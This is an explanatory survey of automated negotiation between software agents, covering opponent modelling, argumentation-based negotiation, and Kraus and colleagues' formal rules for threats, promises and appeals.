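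In the spare-part example, each day of waiting costs the buyer two euros and saves the supplier one. Suppose the buyer has offered 70 euros for delivery in ten days, which gives each side a utility of 10. The supplier replies that it wants 92 euros for delivery in ten days. The buyer refuses to go below a utility of 10, but it has many offers at that level:

| Buyer's possible offer | Buyer's utility | Supplier's utility |
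|---|---|---|
| 70 euros, 10 days | 10 | 10 |
| 80 euros, 5 days | 10 | 15 |
| 88 euros, 1 day | 10 | 19 |

If the buyer treats a one-day difference as equal to a one-euro difference, these offers are 22, 17 and 13 units away from the supplier's. The buyer chooses the closest, 88 euros and one day, and the supplier gains 9 euros without making the buyer worse off. This gain is possible only because the two sides weigh the issues differently. If a day were worth one euro to both, offers that were equally good for the buyer would also be equally good for the supplier.

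The choice also depends on how the buyer measures similarity. If it wrongly assumes that a day matters three times as much to the supplier as a euro, the distances become 22, 27 and 31. The buyer then repeats its old offer and misses the joint gain.

An agent negotiating over many issues cannot check every equally good offer. The algorithm by Faratin and colleagues starts from the other side's last offer and moves in steps towards offers that the agent likes as much as its own. At each step it generates several random candidates and keeps the one most similar to the other side's offer. Its average running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

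In the paper's example of the algorithm, a car dealer has offered a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, but the customer wants a yellow one for £21,000 immediately. The dealer's agent generates three candidate offers of equal value to itself and picks a yellow car for £28,132 in five weeks. The new offer is closer to what the customer wants on colour and delivery, but the price is higher. A customer who cares mostly about price would find it worse, and the dealer's agent cannot know this because it used its own weights to measure similarity.

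Faratin and colleagues chose similarity partly to avoid building an explicit model of the other side. They argue that such models take a lot of computation, that an agent needs a separate one for every partner, and that it has to negotiate many times before it can trust the model. They add that an agent's guesses about its partner's choices may depend on the partner's guesses about the agent's choices, and so on without end.

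### What offers reveal

An agent that models its opponent may try to estimate the other side's preferences, reservation value, deadline or strategy. Preferences consist of the weight of each issue and the value of each option within it. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) surveys the many ways of doing this and classifies them by learning technique.

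An agent's offers are ambiguous evidence of its limit and deadline. Suppose a buyer opens at 100 euros and concedes at a constant rate, reaching 125 after 15 minutes. It may have a limit of 200 euros and a deadline of 60 minutes, or a limit of 150 euros and a deadline of 30 minutes. Both buyers would make the same offers for the first 30 minutes, so a seller that saw only the offers could not tell them apart until one of them left.

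Researchers have usually simplified the problem by estimating one thing and making assumptions about the rest. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, note that Zeng and Sycara used Bayesian learning to estimate a reservation value in single-issue negotiations. Others estimated issue weights or tried to learn an opponent's strategy from a series of negotiations. Hindriks and Tykhonov wanted to learn preferences over several issues within a single negotiation, which typically has only about 5 to 30 moves.

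The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the other side. Each hypothesis ranks the issues by importance and gives each issue a simple preference curve. The curve may rise (a seller's preferences over price), fall (a buyer's), or peak in the middle (the quantity of goods someone needs). The agent can approximate more complicated preferences by mixing hypotheses in different proportions.

To learn from an offer, the agent also needs some idea of how much the offer is worth to the side making it. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the other side opens with its favourite deal, worth 1, and then gives up about 0.05 of utility per round. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it assigns the latest offer a utility close to this prediction. If $u_h$ is the utility according to hypothesis $h$ and $u'$ is the predicted utility, the likelihood of the offer is proportional to

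$$\exp\left(-\frac{(u_h-u')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where a smaller $\sigma$ means that the agent is more confident in its prediction. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's previous probability by this likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a buyer considers two hypotheses about a supplier equally likely. Under the first, the supplier gives price a weight of 0.8 and delivery 0.2, and under the second, the weights are reversed. The supplier opens with its favourite price and delivery date. In its next offer it keeps the price but moves halfway towards the buyer on delivery, so its score for delivery falls from 1 to 0.5.

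According to the first hypothesis, this offer is worth $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ to the supplier. According to the second, it is worth only $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The predicted utility is 0.95. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the likelihoods are in the proportion 0.97 to 0.22, so

$$P(\text{price matters more} \mid \text{offer}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.97}{0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.22} \approx 0.82.$$

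The buyer's estimate of the price weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. If the supplier then keeps its price again and lets its delivery score fall to 0.25, the probability that price matters more rises to about 99 per cent.

The conclusion depends on the assumption about concessions. A supplier that cared mostly about delivery but was in a hurry to settle could have made the same offers, and the buyer would have misread it. Overconfidence makes such mistakes worse. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the first concession alone would have raised the probability above 99 per cent.

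The number of hypotheses is another difficulty. With $n$ issues and $m$ possible curves for each, there are $n! \times m^n$ combinations, so ten issues with five curves each give about 35 trillion. For larger negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov update the probabilities for each weight and each curve separately, using the current best estimates for everything else, which is much faster but less exact.

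### Counting what changes

Frequency models need less computation. They count how many times each issue stays the same from one offer to the next and how many times each option appears. This assumes that an agent makes fewer changes to the issues it cares about and asks more often for the options it likes.

Suppose a supplier makes five successive offers, asking for delivery in 10, 8, 6, 8 and 5 days. The first four offers specify the same type of contract, and the last specifies a different one. In one simple scheme, the buyer starts with a weight of 0.5 for each issue and adds 0.1 whenever an issue stays the same from one offer to the next. The contract type stays the same three times, so its weight rises to 0.8, while the weight for delivery remains 0.5 because the date changes every time. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.62 and 0.38.

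The method does not require the buyer to guess how much the supplier concedes in each round. It works better for issues with a few distinct options than for prices, since an agent may never name the same price twice. A supplier can also easily mislead the buyer by refusing to compromise on an unimportant issue so that it looks important, then demanding a large concession in return for giving way.

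### What opponent models add

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their Bayesian agent in a negotiation with four issues and 810,000 possible deals. The agent made trade-offs as in the earlier method, but chose the offer its model rated best for the other side. They had different agents play a dealer against the same buyer, which used the similarity method.

| Dealer's method | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
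|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Similarity trade-offs | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Concession without a model | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement over plain concession comes from making trade-offs at all. Adding the learned model improves the dealer's result by 0.05 and makes the buyer's slightly worse. In another test, on job terms, the similarity method more often made offers that were worse for both sides than earlier ones, because it assumed that all issues were equally important. Only the Bayesian agents reached a nearly Pareto-efficient deal.

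The advantage shrank in a negotiation with ten issues and about seven million possible deals, where the agent had to use the faster approximation. It then performed about as well as the similarity method, although its final agreement was still somewhat better. All these tests used opponents whose behaviour suited the model's assumption of gradual concession, so they give little evidence of how well it would cope with a bluffer.

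The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has provided a wider range of opponents since 2010. In its early editions, programs written by different teams bargained over several issues under a time limit, without knowing each other's preferences or strategies. According to TU Delft, the entrant AgentFSEGA used Bayesian learning to estimate how the other side ranked the issues and its utility for each. HardHeaded, the 2011 winner, used frequency counting.

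An agent that models its opponent may win for other reasons, because competing agents differ in many ways. To separate these effects, Baarslag and colleagues divided agents into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and a rule for accepting offers, and recombined the parts. They reported in 2014 that the choice of bidding strategy affected the results far more than the choice of opponent model. An agent that concedes too quickly gets a poor deal even if it knows exactly what the other side wants.

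The organisers have since varied what agents have to find out. In the main negotiation league in 2024, each agent knew the other side's preferences but not its reservation value. In 2025, an agent had to negotiate with several others in turn, and the value of one deal could depend on the other deals. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses the competition as a template for a benchmark of language-model agents.

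*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on Bayesian models. Six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, negotiated over the construction of a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. The researchers ran 500 trials with each method and measured how often all the agents agreed.

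Without an explicit opponent model, all six agents agreed in 37 per cent of trials. When every agent had a Bayesian model that learned from offers, the figure rose to 56 per cent. It rose to 62 per cent when the model also used what the agents said, for example that one issue was more important than another. When only the agent leading the negotiation had a model, using language raised agreement only from 45 to 46 per cent.

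Agreement among at least five parties, including the two with a veto, was slightly more common with the model that used offers alone than with the model that also used language, at 92 per cent against 89. Konishi and colleagues also asked the language model to estimate the other parties' scores directly. Its estimates were almost as accurate as those of the combined Bayesian model, but when every agent used them, full agreement fell to 32 per cent. A more accurate estimate of preferences therefore does not guarantee a better negotiation. The combined model assumes that the agents are broadly truthful and does not estimate their reservation values.

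### Preferences without reasons

An opponent model of this kind can record that a supplier gives delivery a weight of 0.4, has a limit of 70 euros and concedes slowly, but not why. The same offers could come from a supplier that is short of drivers, wants to combine several orders in one van, or wrongly believes that the buyer's warehouse is shut until Friday.

Sierra and colleagues let an agent's strategy depend on its own mental state, which may include beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, but they leave the contents of that state to the designer. Their tactics respond to the other side's offers without representing the beliefs or goals behind them. Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent treats the other side's preferences as fixed and uses each new offer as more evidence about them.

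Knowing how much weight the other side gives each issue is often enough for exchanging offers over known issues. Kraus and colleagues' claim that effective negotiation requires reasoning about beliefs, desires, goals and intentions is therefore too strong if it covers this kind of bargaining. But a buyer that knows only the weights has no way to get faster delivery from a supplier except to pay for it. If the supplier is slow because it wrongly believes the warehouse is closed, the buyer could get the part sooner without paying more by telling it that the warehouse is open.

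## What arguments add to offers

A buyer that tells its supplier the warehouse is open is making an argument. Arguments can also be threats or promises, but much of the case for arguing is based on simpler messages that explain a refusal or correct a mistake.

### Where offers fall short

In one example from the survey of argumentation-based negotiation by Rahwan and colleagues, a trade union's agent rejects an offer that includes a new pension plan, and management's agent replies with a different pension plan. The union wants shorter working hours and has no objection to the pensions. If its agent had said so, management's agent would not have proposed another pension plan. An opponent model that estimates how much weight the union gives each issue would not have helped, because working hours were not yet one of the issues being negotiated.

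Offers can also lead to poor deals when an agent's preferences rest on a false belief. In *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney describe a car buyer who values safety at $18,000 and cheap spare parts at $12,000. The buyer believes that Volvos are safe and that Toyotas have cheap parts but are less safe, and knows nothing about Hondas. In fact, Toyotas and Hondas are both safe and have cheap parts.

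| Deal | Buyer's estimate of the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo for $10,000 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Toyota for $10,000 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Honda for $8,000 | Unknown | 30 − 8 = 22 |

If the two sides exchange only offers, the buyer will haggle over the Volvo. A good haggler might get a few hundred dollars off and still miss a car worth $12,000 more. The buyer cannot rank the Honda, and so will not consider it, until someone supplies the missing facts. Agents that exchange only offers can reach only deals that both find acceptable given their current beliefs.

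The buyer's ranking can change several times as new facts come in. The buyer puts the Toyota ahead of the Volvo after learning that Toyotas are safe, then puts the Honda first after learning about it. If the seller then mentions a new $3,000 tax cut for locally made cars, the gain from the Toyota rises to 23 and the buyer prefers it to the Honda. The values the buyer places on safety (18) and cheap parts (12) do not change.

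An agent's preferences can also have gaps for reasons other than wrong or missing facts. According to the survey, an agent may have no settled preferences about an unfamiliar product, or may have all the relevant information but no time to work through it.

### Critiques, counter-proposals and justifications

*On Argumentation-Based Negotiation* (Jennings, Parsons and colleagues, 1998) describes two kinds of feedback that are more useful than a plain refusal. In a critique, an agent comments on which parts of a proposal it likes or dislikes. In a counter-proposal, it offers an alternative that suits it better. An agent can support a proposal, critique or counter-proposal with a justification, which is a reason for its position or for the other side to agree.

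These messages affect the region of acceptable deals in different ways. In the spare-part example, the supplier had another customer and wanted at least 99 euros for next-day delivery, while the buyer would pay no more than 98. A critique would save time by showing each agent the other's limits, but it would not change those limits.

A counter-proposal can create an overlap by adding an issue. Suppose the supplier offers to take away the buyer's broken part, which is worth 5 euros to the supplier as scrap and nothing to the buyer. The supplier can now accept as little as 94 euros, so any price from 94 to 98 suits both. In a similar case from the survey, a manager who cannot agree to a pay rise offers shorter hours instead.

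A justification can move a limit without changing the terms. If the supplier shows that the part will last longer than the buyer assumed, making it worth 130 euros to the buyer rather than 100, the buyer will pay up to 128 euros for next-day delivery. If the supplier instead points out that a holiday will close the buyer's workshop for the next ten days, so that waiting until then costs the buyer nothing, the buyer will pay up to 100 euros for delivery in ten days, and the supplier will accept 90.

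### The picture and the mirror

*Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) gives a well-known example in which a justification passes from one agent's reasoning into another's. The example involves two home-improvement agents, here called A and B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Possessions | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
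| Known methods | Hammer and nail for a picture; screw and screwdriver for a mirror | Hammer and nail for a mirror |
| Beliefs about the other | B has a nail | None |

Both agents reason with the same simple rules. An agent that intends something and knows only one way to achieve it also intends to get whatever that method requires. If it knows several ways, it intends only one of them. An agent that gives an object away no longer has it. Each agent hands over an object it does not intend to use if the other asks for it, and believes whatever the other tells it.

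Agent A starts by working out what it needs:

$$I_A(\text{hang picture}) \Rightarrow I_A(\text{have nail}) \Rightarrow I_A(B \text{ gives } A \text{ the nail}),$$

where $I_A$ marks an intention of A's. The last of these is an intention-that, since only B can carry it out. A therefore asks B for the nail and sends its reasoning along with the request. For Parsons and colleagues, an argument consists of a conclusion and every step that led to it, including the rules used, because the receiver may reason by different rules and be unable to reconstruct the steps.

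B then reasons from its own intention:

$$I_B(\text{hang mirror}) \Rightarrow I_B(\text{have nail}) \Rightarrow I_B(\text{not give } A \text{ the nail}).$$

This argument rebuts A's, meaning that their conclusions conflict. Neither argument is stronger, so B prefers the one that serves its own intention. B refuses and sends A that argument.

A can now look for a weak step in B's reasoning. B needs the nail only because it knows no other way to hang a mirror. A knows that a screw and screwdriver would also work. It has both, does not intend to hang a mirror itself, and would hand them over if B asked. A combines these points into an argument that B does not have to keep the nail. This argument undercuts B's because it attacks a step in B's reasoning rather than its conclusion.

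B has no objection to A's new argument, so it adds the screw method to its beliefs. It now knows two ways to hang a mirror, and the rule for an agent with only one method no longer applies. B therefore has no reason to keep the nail and drops its intention not to give it away. A gets the nail, B asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both can achieve their goals. B still intends to hang the mirror, and has changed only its belief about how to do so and the intention to keep the nail, which depended on that belief.

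A could have offered the same screw and screwdriver for the nail without explaining their use. B would have refused, because the offer had value to B only once it learned that they could help to hang a mirror.

At the start, A knew only that B had a nail. A learned from B's refusal what B wanted to do, how B planned to do it, and that B knew of no other way. A needed all of this to find the argument that worked, so the example gives some support to Kraus and colleagues' claim that agents must reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. But A did not need a model of B's mind before it started talking, because B supplied one by explaining its refusal; without that explanation, A would have had to guess.

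The agents reach agreement partly because they trust each other. B accepts A's claim about screws without checking it, and would lose its nail for nothing if the claim were false. The example also doesn't explain how B would have carried out its original plan, which requires a hammer that Parsons and colleagues do not list among B's possessions.

The outcome also depends on the agents' design. Parsons and colleagues link A's beliefs, desires and intentions so that it intends only what it also desires and believes. They note that with the other standard sets of links, A could not have proved that it had no use for the screw and screwdriver, and so could not have made its final suggestion.

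### Asking what the other side wants it for

In the picture-and-mirror example, B reveals its goal while defending a refusal. An agent can also ask about the other's goal directly. This is interest-based negotiation, which Roger Fisher and William Ury first developed for human negotiators. Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum applied it to software agents in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*. They reasoned that an agent has its preferences because they serve its goals, so another agent may be able to influence those preferences.

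*An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a customer who wants to rent a car for four days. The customer will pay at most $250, and the agency will not go below $300. The agency asks what the car is for. The customer wants to drive to a conference in Sydney, so the agency suggests flying and sells the customer a ticket for $250. The customer had not known that flights were so cheap. If the agency makes $100 on the ticket and would have made $100 by renting out the car for $400, it has earned its full profit without conceding anything.

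Pasquier and colleagues then tested the idea in simulations. Each agent had a main goal that it could achieve through various combinations of smaller goals and resources. It had to estimate the value of resources it did not own, and it could be wrong. Some pairs only bargained, and each new offer was halfway between the two agents' last offers. In other pairs, an agent could also ask why its partner wanted something and suggest a plan that seemed cheaper.

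When one agent was buying and the other selling, adding these questions to bargaining left one side better off, and the other no worse off, than bargaining alone. The result did not hold in more complex encounters. An agent's suggestion is only as good as its own cost estimates. In the simulations, both agents already know every possible way to achieve every goal. This tests whether they can correct each other's mistakes about cost, but not whether they can discover a new method, which was B's problem with the mirror.

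Earlier, in *On the benefits of exploiting underlying goals in argument-based negotiation*, Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues formally compared the deals agents can reach by revealing their goals with those they can reach by alternating offers. They showed that exchanging goals may increase the utility of the outcome.

### Can arguing make the outcome worse?

Amgoud and Vesic (2011) argue in *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues* that exchanging arguments can improve the quality of an outcome but can never reduce it.

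In their main example, two professors are choosing a research assistant. One ranks the candidates Carla, John, Mary, and the other ranks them John, Carla, Mary. If they can only exchange names, either one of them gives way, they settle on Mary, or they hire nobody. But the first professor mentions that Carla has the better publication record and has recently done interesting work on the second professor's topic. The second professor did not know this and now prefers Carla too.

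In the model, each agent has a stock of arguments about the possible deals and about the facts. It ranks highest the deals with at least one supporting argument that survives the objections to it, then deals with no arguments in their favour, and last the deals whose supporting arguments all fail. When an agent receives a new argument, it adds it to its stock and ranks the deals again.

Amgoud and Vesic call a deal ideal if both agents would accept it after hearing every argument that either of them has. They prove that if an ideal deal exists, some exchange of arguments leads to it, though in the extreme case the agents must tell each other every argument they have. If the agents exchange only offers, their rankings of the deals never change, so a pair that starts with no deal acceptable to both can agree only if one of them settles for less.

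The proof assumes that both agents consider the same set of deals and agree on which arguments conflict. It also assumes that each agent has fixed views about which arguments are stronger. These views may differ, so the agents can know all the same arguments and still disagree. Amgoud and Vesic also leave out the protocol and the agents' strategies. They show that a good conversation exists, but self-interested agents may have reasons not to have it. For example, a seller who knows about a defect may prefer not to mention it.

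The claim that arguing never makes things worse also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Amgoud and Vesic describe a buyer who prefers one of two houses because it has an extra bathroom, but changes her mind when she learns that it uses a lot of energy. She might have bought the house without this argument, and now there may be no deal at all. Amgoud and Vesic count this as an improvement because the buyer has avoided a house she would not have wanted. But the seller has lost a sale, and anyone who judges a method by how many deals it produces would count it as a failure.

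Rahwan and colleagues, however, compare arguing with bargaining and prove that arguing can leave agents worse off. An agent that starts with the right preference may abandon it because the other side lies, or because the agent itself reasons badly or runs out of time. For example, if the house buyer hears about the energy use but the talks end before she learns that solar panels cover most of it, she is worse off than if she had heard neither fact.

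The two results are compatible because they are based on different standards. Rahwan and colleagues judge a deal by what the agents actually get from it, while Amgoud and Vesic judge it by what the agents would choose after hearing all the arguments, even if some are false. The warning from Rahwan and colleagues matters more to a designer, since real agents have deadlines and may meet liars.

### When arguing costs more than it gains

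Arguments take time to produce and evaluate, and an agent that is refused often has other options. In *Is it worth arguing?*, Karunatillake and Jennings simulated a community of self-interested agents to find out when arguing is the best option.

Each agent in the simulation has one skill and a task that requires several. In the sample problem, an agent earns £6,000 for a task with four steps in four consecutive time slots. It can do two of the steps itself and has to hire other agents for the rest. With typical settings, an agent with a £10,000 task planned for 50 slots loses £50 for each extra slot it takes. Buyers want the lowest price and sellers the highest, and a seller may abandon an agreement without penalty if it gets a better offer.

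An agent whose offer meets a refusal can respond in three ways:

- It can argue. The seller explains its refusal, for example by saying that it has no time free in that slot, or suggests other times when it would do the work for the price offered. The buyer uses this information to make a better proposal.
- It can evade the conflict by looking for another agent with the same skill.
- It can re-plan, which means delaying the step and accepting the penalty.

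Arguing resolved conflicts effectively when resources were scarce, but when resources were plentiful it took more effort and achieved less than evading the conflict or re-planning. Agents that combined arguing with evasion did better than agents that always used one or the other.

A rough calculation shows why the scarcity of alternatives matters. Suppose arguing costs an agent £10 and persuades the seller half the time. If the only alternative is a delay that costs £50, arguing reduces the average loss from £50 to £35, including the £10. If another seller will do the job for £5 more, the agent should hire that seller, because arguing first would cost £12.50 on average.

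The arguments in this simulation were very simple. Buyers already knew everything about their own tasks, so no seller could show a buyer a better way to do its task, as A does for B in the mirror example. Arguments may therefore be able to achieve more than these results suggest. They may also take more work, because the agents in the simulation were all honest and never had to check whether a reason was true.

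Later work found the same pattern in more detail. Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues report that arguing becomes less beneficial as resources increase, that it helps agents with imperfect knowledge, and that it is more efficient early in a negotiation than late. In a doctoral thesis, Karunatillake found that agents did better when they chose when to argue than when they argued exhaustively. Black (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, found little existing work that tested argumentation-based dialogues by simulation.

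### Arguments as information

A game theorist could reply that none of this requires a new kind of negotiation, because an argument only gives the receiver information, and game theorists can already model a change of mind as updating beliefs about the facts.

The car buyer's change of mind fits this view well. Let $q$ be the probability that the buyer gives to Toyotas being safe. The expected gain from the Toyota is then

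$$12 + 18q - 10 = 2 + 18q,$$

which exceeds the Volvo's gain of 8 when $q$ is above one third. An argument that raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the buyer switch to the Toyota. Amgoud and Vesic object that game-theoretic methods keep an agent's preferences fixed, but here only the ranking of the cars has changed.

Game theory also addresses why the buyer should believe the seller, a question that many models of argument ignore. The agents in the picture-and-mirror example, for instance, simply believe what they hear. In one version of the car example, the seller wants to get rid of old Toyota stock. She would call the cars safe whether or not they were, so the buyer should be swayed by an independent laboratory's test report but not by her word alone. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove their claims, buyers should treat silence as a bad sign,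 which can force sellers to reveal what they know.

The reply works less well when an agent is certain of something false. If the buyer is sure that Toyotas are unsafe, $q$ is zero, and no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, so the modeller has to give the buyer some doubt in advance. Similarly, a standard model would require B to have assigned a probability to the screw method before A mentioned it. Game theorists have since addressed this difficulty with models of players who are unaware of some of their options, but these models are more complicated, and the modeller still has to specify what each player might become aware of.

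Pasquier and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Agents in a game-theoretic model can remove uncertainty by revealing all their private information before they negotiate, but this can take a lot of communication, and it exposes facts an agent would rather keep secret, such as its reservation value. The car rental agency needed to ask only one question, and the customer did not have to reveal the most it would pay.

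So game theory can represent most of what arguments do, and it explains better than most argumentation models when an agent should believe an argument. It helps a designer less in deciding which of an agent's many facts to mention. A may have known hundreds of facts about tools, walls and paint that B did not, and only B's explanation of its refusal showed A that it should mention the screw and screwdriver.

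## Threats, promises and appeals

An agent with a model of the other side can choose an argument without waiting for the other side to explain a refusal. The model has to include some idea of what the other side wants, how much it values each of those things, and what it has overlooked.

### A mediator's model of each side

Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, from the 1980s, was an early attempt to build such an agent. It mediated hypothetical contract disputes between a company and a union. According to Sycara's *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (1991), it negotiated with each side separately. If one side rejected a settlement, the program either improved it or argued for it (Sycara, *Dispute Mediation*, 1990).

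*Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985) describes a program that stores the goals of the side it is trying to persuade as a tree. A company's tree has higher profits at the top. Below that are lower production costs and higher sales, and further down are ways to achieve those, such as lower labour costs or better quality. The tree also records how important each goal is to the company. If the program has no information about a company, it can start from a standard tree or one for a similar company.

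The program can make a rejected proposal more attractive in two ways, by changing how important the disputed issue is to the listener or by changing how much the listener values the proposed figure.

Suppose a union rejects a wage settlement as too low, and the mediator replies that higher wages would make the company uncompetitive and force it to lay off workers. If the union cares more about jobs than about wages, it will give up the higher wages. It already valued jobs, but had not considered that a rise could lead to layoffs. *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (Sycara, 1988) describes such arguments as a way to change the agents' utilities until they can reach a compromise.

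The mediator uses comparisons to change the listener's view of a figure. If a union thinks ten cents an hour per worker is too little for health benefits, the mediator points to contracts in which that union or others accepted the same amount or less. Sycara-Cyranski explains that people judge whether a figure is low by what others in their position have settled for.

The model can be wrong, and the program uses the listener's objections to correct it. In one example, a textile company refuses to base promotions and layoffs on length of service. The mediator argues that doing so would improve morale and make the plant more efficient. The company objects that many of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. The mediator adds this concern to the model and retrieves a similar dispute, in which the union accepted an exception for key employees in exchange for extra protection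 for its own officers. The mediator proposes the same compromise, and the company agrees.

Sycara-Cyranski ranks six kinds of argument by their usual persuasive power. Appeals to a principle, such as workers' right to a decent living standard, are the weakest, and threats are the strongest. The listener's goals can change the ranking. For example, an appeal to principle carries more weight with a company that worries about its public image.

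### The 1998 rules

A mediator argues about a deal between two other parties. Kraus and colleagues wanted agents that could argue on their own behalf. They state that an agent needs three abilities to negotiate effectively:

- It can represent and maintain a model of its own beliefs, desires, goals and intentions.
- It can reason about the beliefs, desires, goals and intentions of other agents.
- It can influence other agents' beliefs, intentions and behaviour.

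An agent may not always need all three, but Kraus and colleagues' rules show how it could use them. The rules cover six types of argument that people commonly find persuasive: threats, promises of a reward, appeals to a past promise, counterexamples, appeals to prevailing practice and appeals to self-interest. Kraus and colleagues chose human arguments partly because their agents might have to negotiate with people, and partly so that designers could follow what the agents were doing. They do not claim the list is complete, and they offer the rules only as possible ways to produce each argument.

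All six rules apply after one agent, the persuader, has asked another, the persuadee, to do something and the persuadee has refused.

### Threats

Call the persuader $j$, the persuadee $i$, the requested action $a$ and the threatened action $b$. The persuader makes the threat if it believes all of the following:

- $\mathrm{Do}(i,a) \rightarrow \neg g_1$: the requested action would defeat one of the persuadee's goals, $g_1$. This is probably why it refused.
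- $\mathrm{Do}(j,b) \rightarrow \neg g_2$: the threatened action would defeat another of its goals, $g_2$.
- $\mathrm{Pref}_i(g_2, g_1)$: the persuadee prefers $g_2$ to $g_1$.
- $\mathrm{Cred}(b,a,i)$: the persuadee will find the threat credible.
- $\mathrm{Appropriate}(b,a,i)$: $b$ is a suitable choice among the threats available.

It then repeats the request and adds the argument $\neg\mathrm{Do}(i,a) \rightarrow \mathrm{Do}(j,b)$, meaning that if the persuadee does not do $a$, the persuader will do $b$. The same rule covers demands that the persuadee stop doing something, in which case $a$ means not doing it.

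In the Mars example, $g_1$ is the digging that the camera robot would have to interrupt for the scan. Instead of offering to sort samples, the hand robot could threaten to smash the camera robot's lens. The threat can succeed only if the camera robot values a working camera ($g_2$) more than the digging time it would lose.

For the threat to be credible, the camera robot must believe that the hand robot can smash the lens, and that the hand robot wants the scan more than it wants to avoid the consequences of smashing the lens. The hand robot therefore has to consider what the camera robot believes about the hand robot's abilities and preferences. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind. It is second-order when it includes what others attribute to oneself, as it does here.

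The conditions $\mathrm{Cred}$ and $\mathrm{Appropriate}$ stand for further rules that the designer must supply. For example, a persuader may open with its strongest threat, or start with a mild one and escalate after each refusal.

As written, the rule treats a goal as either met or defeated. If the camera robot's goal is to dig all day, a five-minute scan defeats it just as a five-hour scan would. For the agent to distinguish the two scans, its designer would have to divide its goals more finely or use numerical values.

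### Promises and appeals

The other five rules differ in the kind of refusal that triggers them and in what the persuader has to believe.

| Argument | Trigger | What the persuader must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a reward | A refusal | It can do something that serves a goal the persuadee prefers to the one behind its refusal |
| Appeal to past promise | A refusal | The persuadee once promised this action in return for something |
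| Counterexample | A refusal that names the goal at risk | The persuadee has already done something that conflicted with the same goal |
| Appeal to prevailing practice | A refusal that names the goal at risk | Another agent with that goal took the requested action, and the goal did not suffer |
| Appeal to self-interest | A refusal | The action would serve one of the persuadee's desires |

A promise has the same structure as a threat, except that the persuader offers to advance the preferred goal instead of threatening to defeat it. The persuader must also believe that the persuadee will find the promise credible. A sales agent, for example, might offer a free servicing plan and blank cassettes to a customer who is undecided about a video recorder. In Kraus and colleagues' program, a persuader looks for a reward that it can easily provide and that the persuadee cannot provide for itself.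 The hand robot's offer to sort samples is such a reward, because the camera robot has no nimble hand.

If the camera robot accepts that offer and does the scan, it can later appeal to the hand robot's promise. The appeal requires a record of past messages, but no knowledge of the hand robot's goals. Kraus and colleagues expect it to work because people like to be consistent, and because an agent that negotiates repeatedly wants others to believe its promises. Their rule checks that the persuadee made the promise, but not that the persuader kept its side of the bargain, so a designer would need to add that condition.

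An example of arguing by counterexample involves a third robot, which is good at navigation. It refuses to survey an area because pockets of heat might damage its circuits. The hand robot points out that in the past two days the navigation robot has withstood much higher temperatures, from explosions used in digging, with no sign of damage.

This example doesn't quite match the rule, which requires the persuader to believe that the earlier action also defeated the persuadee's goal. That would show that the persuadee is inconsistent. But the navigator's circuits survived, so the hand robot is really arguing that the danger is smaller than the navigator thinks. The navigator could answer a charge of inconsistency by saying that it had been careless before, but it would have more trouble dismissing two days of heat without damage.

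An appeal to prevailing practice cites someone else's experience. In one example, a student who is talented at baseball refuses extra practice because it might hurt her grades. Her teacher replies that last year's star player was also an A student. The strength of the argument depends on how similar the two cases are. If the hand robot has better shielding than the navigator, its survival in the heat is little evidence of what would happen to the navigator.

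In both arguments, the persuadee has named the goal it is worried about, so the persuader does not have to guess. For an appeal to self-interest, the persuader has to know of a desire the persuadee did not mention. For example, an employee who wants her company to pay for Japanese lessons might point out that the company will soon face stiff competition from Japan and could use someone who knows the language.

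The rule refers to the persuadee's desires rather than its goals, so a persuader can justify an action that conflicts with the persuadee's current goals by citing a desire that the persuadee is not pursuing.

Self-interest can also be a reason to give up a plan. Suppose two robots, A and B, both intend to dig at the same site on Tuesday, which would ruin the work of both. A proposes that it dig in the morning and B in the evening. B refuses because this would halve its output. A then explains that if they both dig all day, neither will get much, and half a day's output is better than that.

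### What the listener remembers and infers

Kraus and colleagues also use the logic to define types of agent. A persuader's beliefs about the persuadee's type limit which arguments are worth sending.

Ordinary threats do not work on an agent without memory. Suppose carrying out a threat would leave the persuader worse off. Once the persuadee has refused, the persuader's only reason to carry it out is to make its next threat more believable. The persuader has no such reason if the persuadee will not remember, so the threat is empty. The same is true of a promise to do something later that would leave the persuader worse off. The exception is a bounded threat or reward, for which the persuader has already made arrangements. For example, if the hand robot had set a timer to drop a rock on the camera unless the robot cancelled it, the threat would not depend on the robot's reputation.

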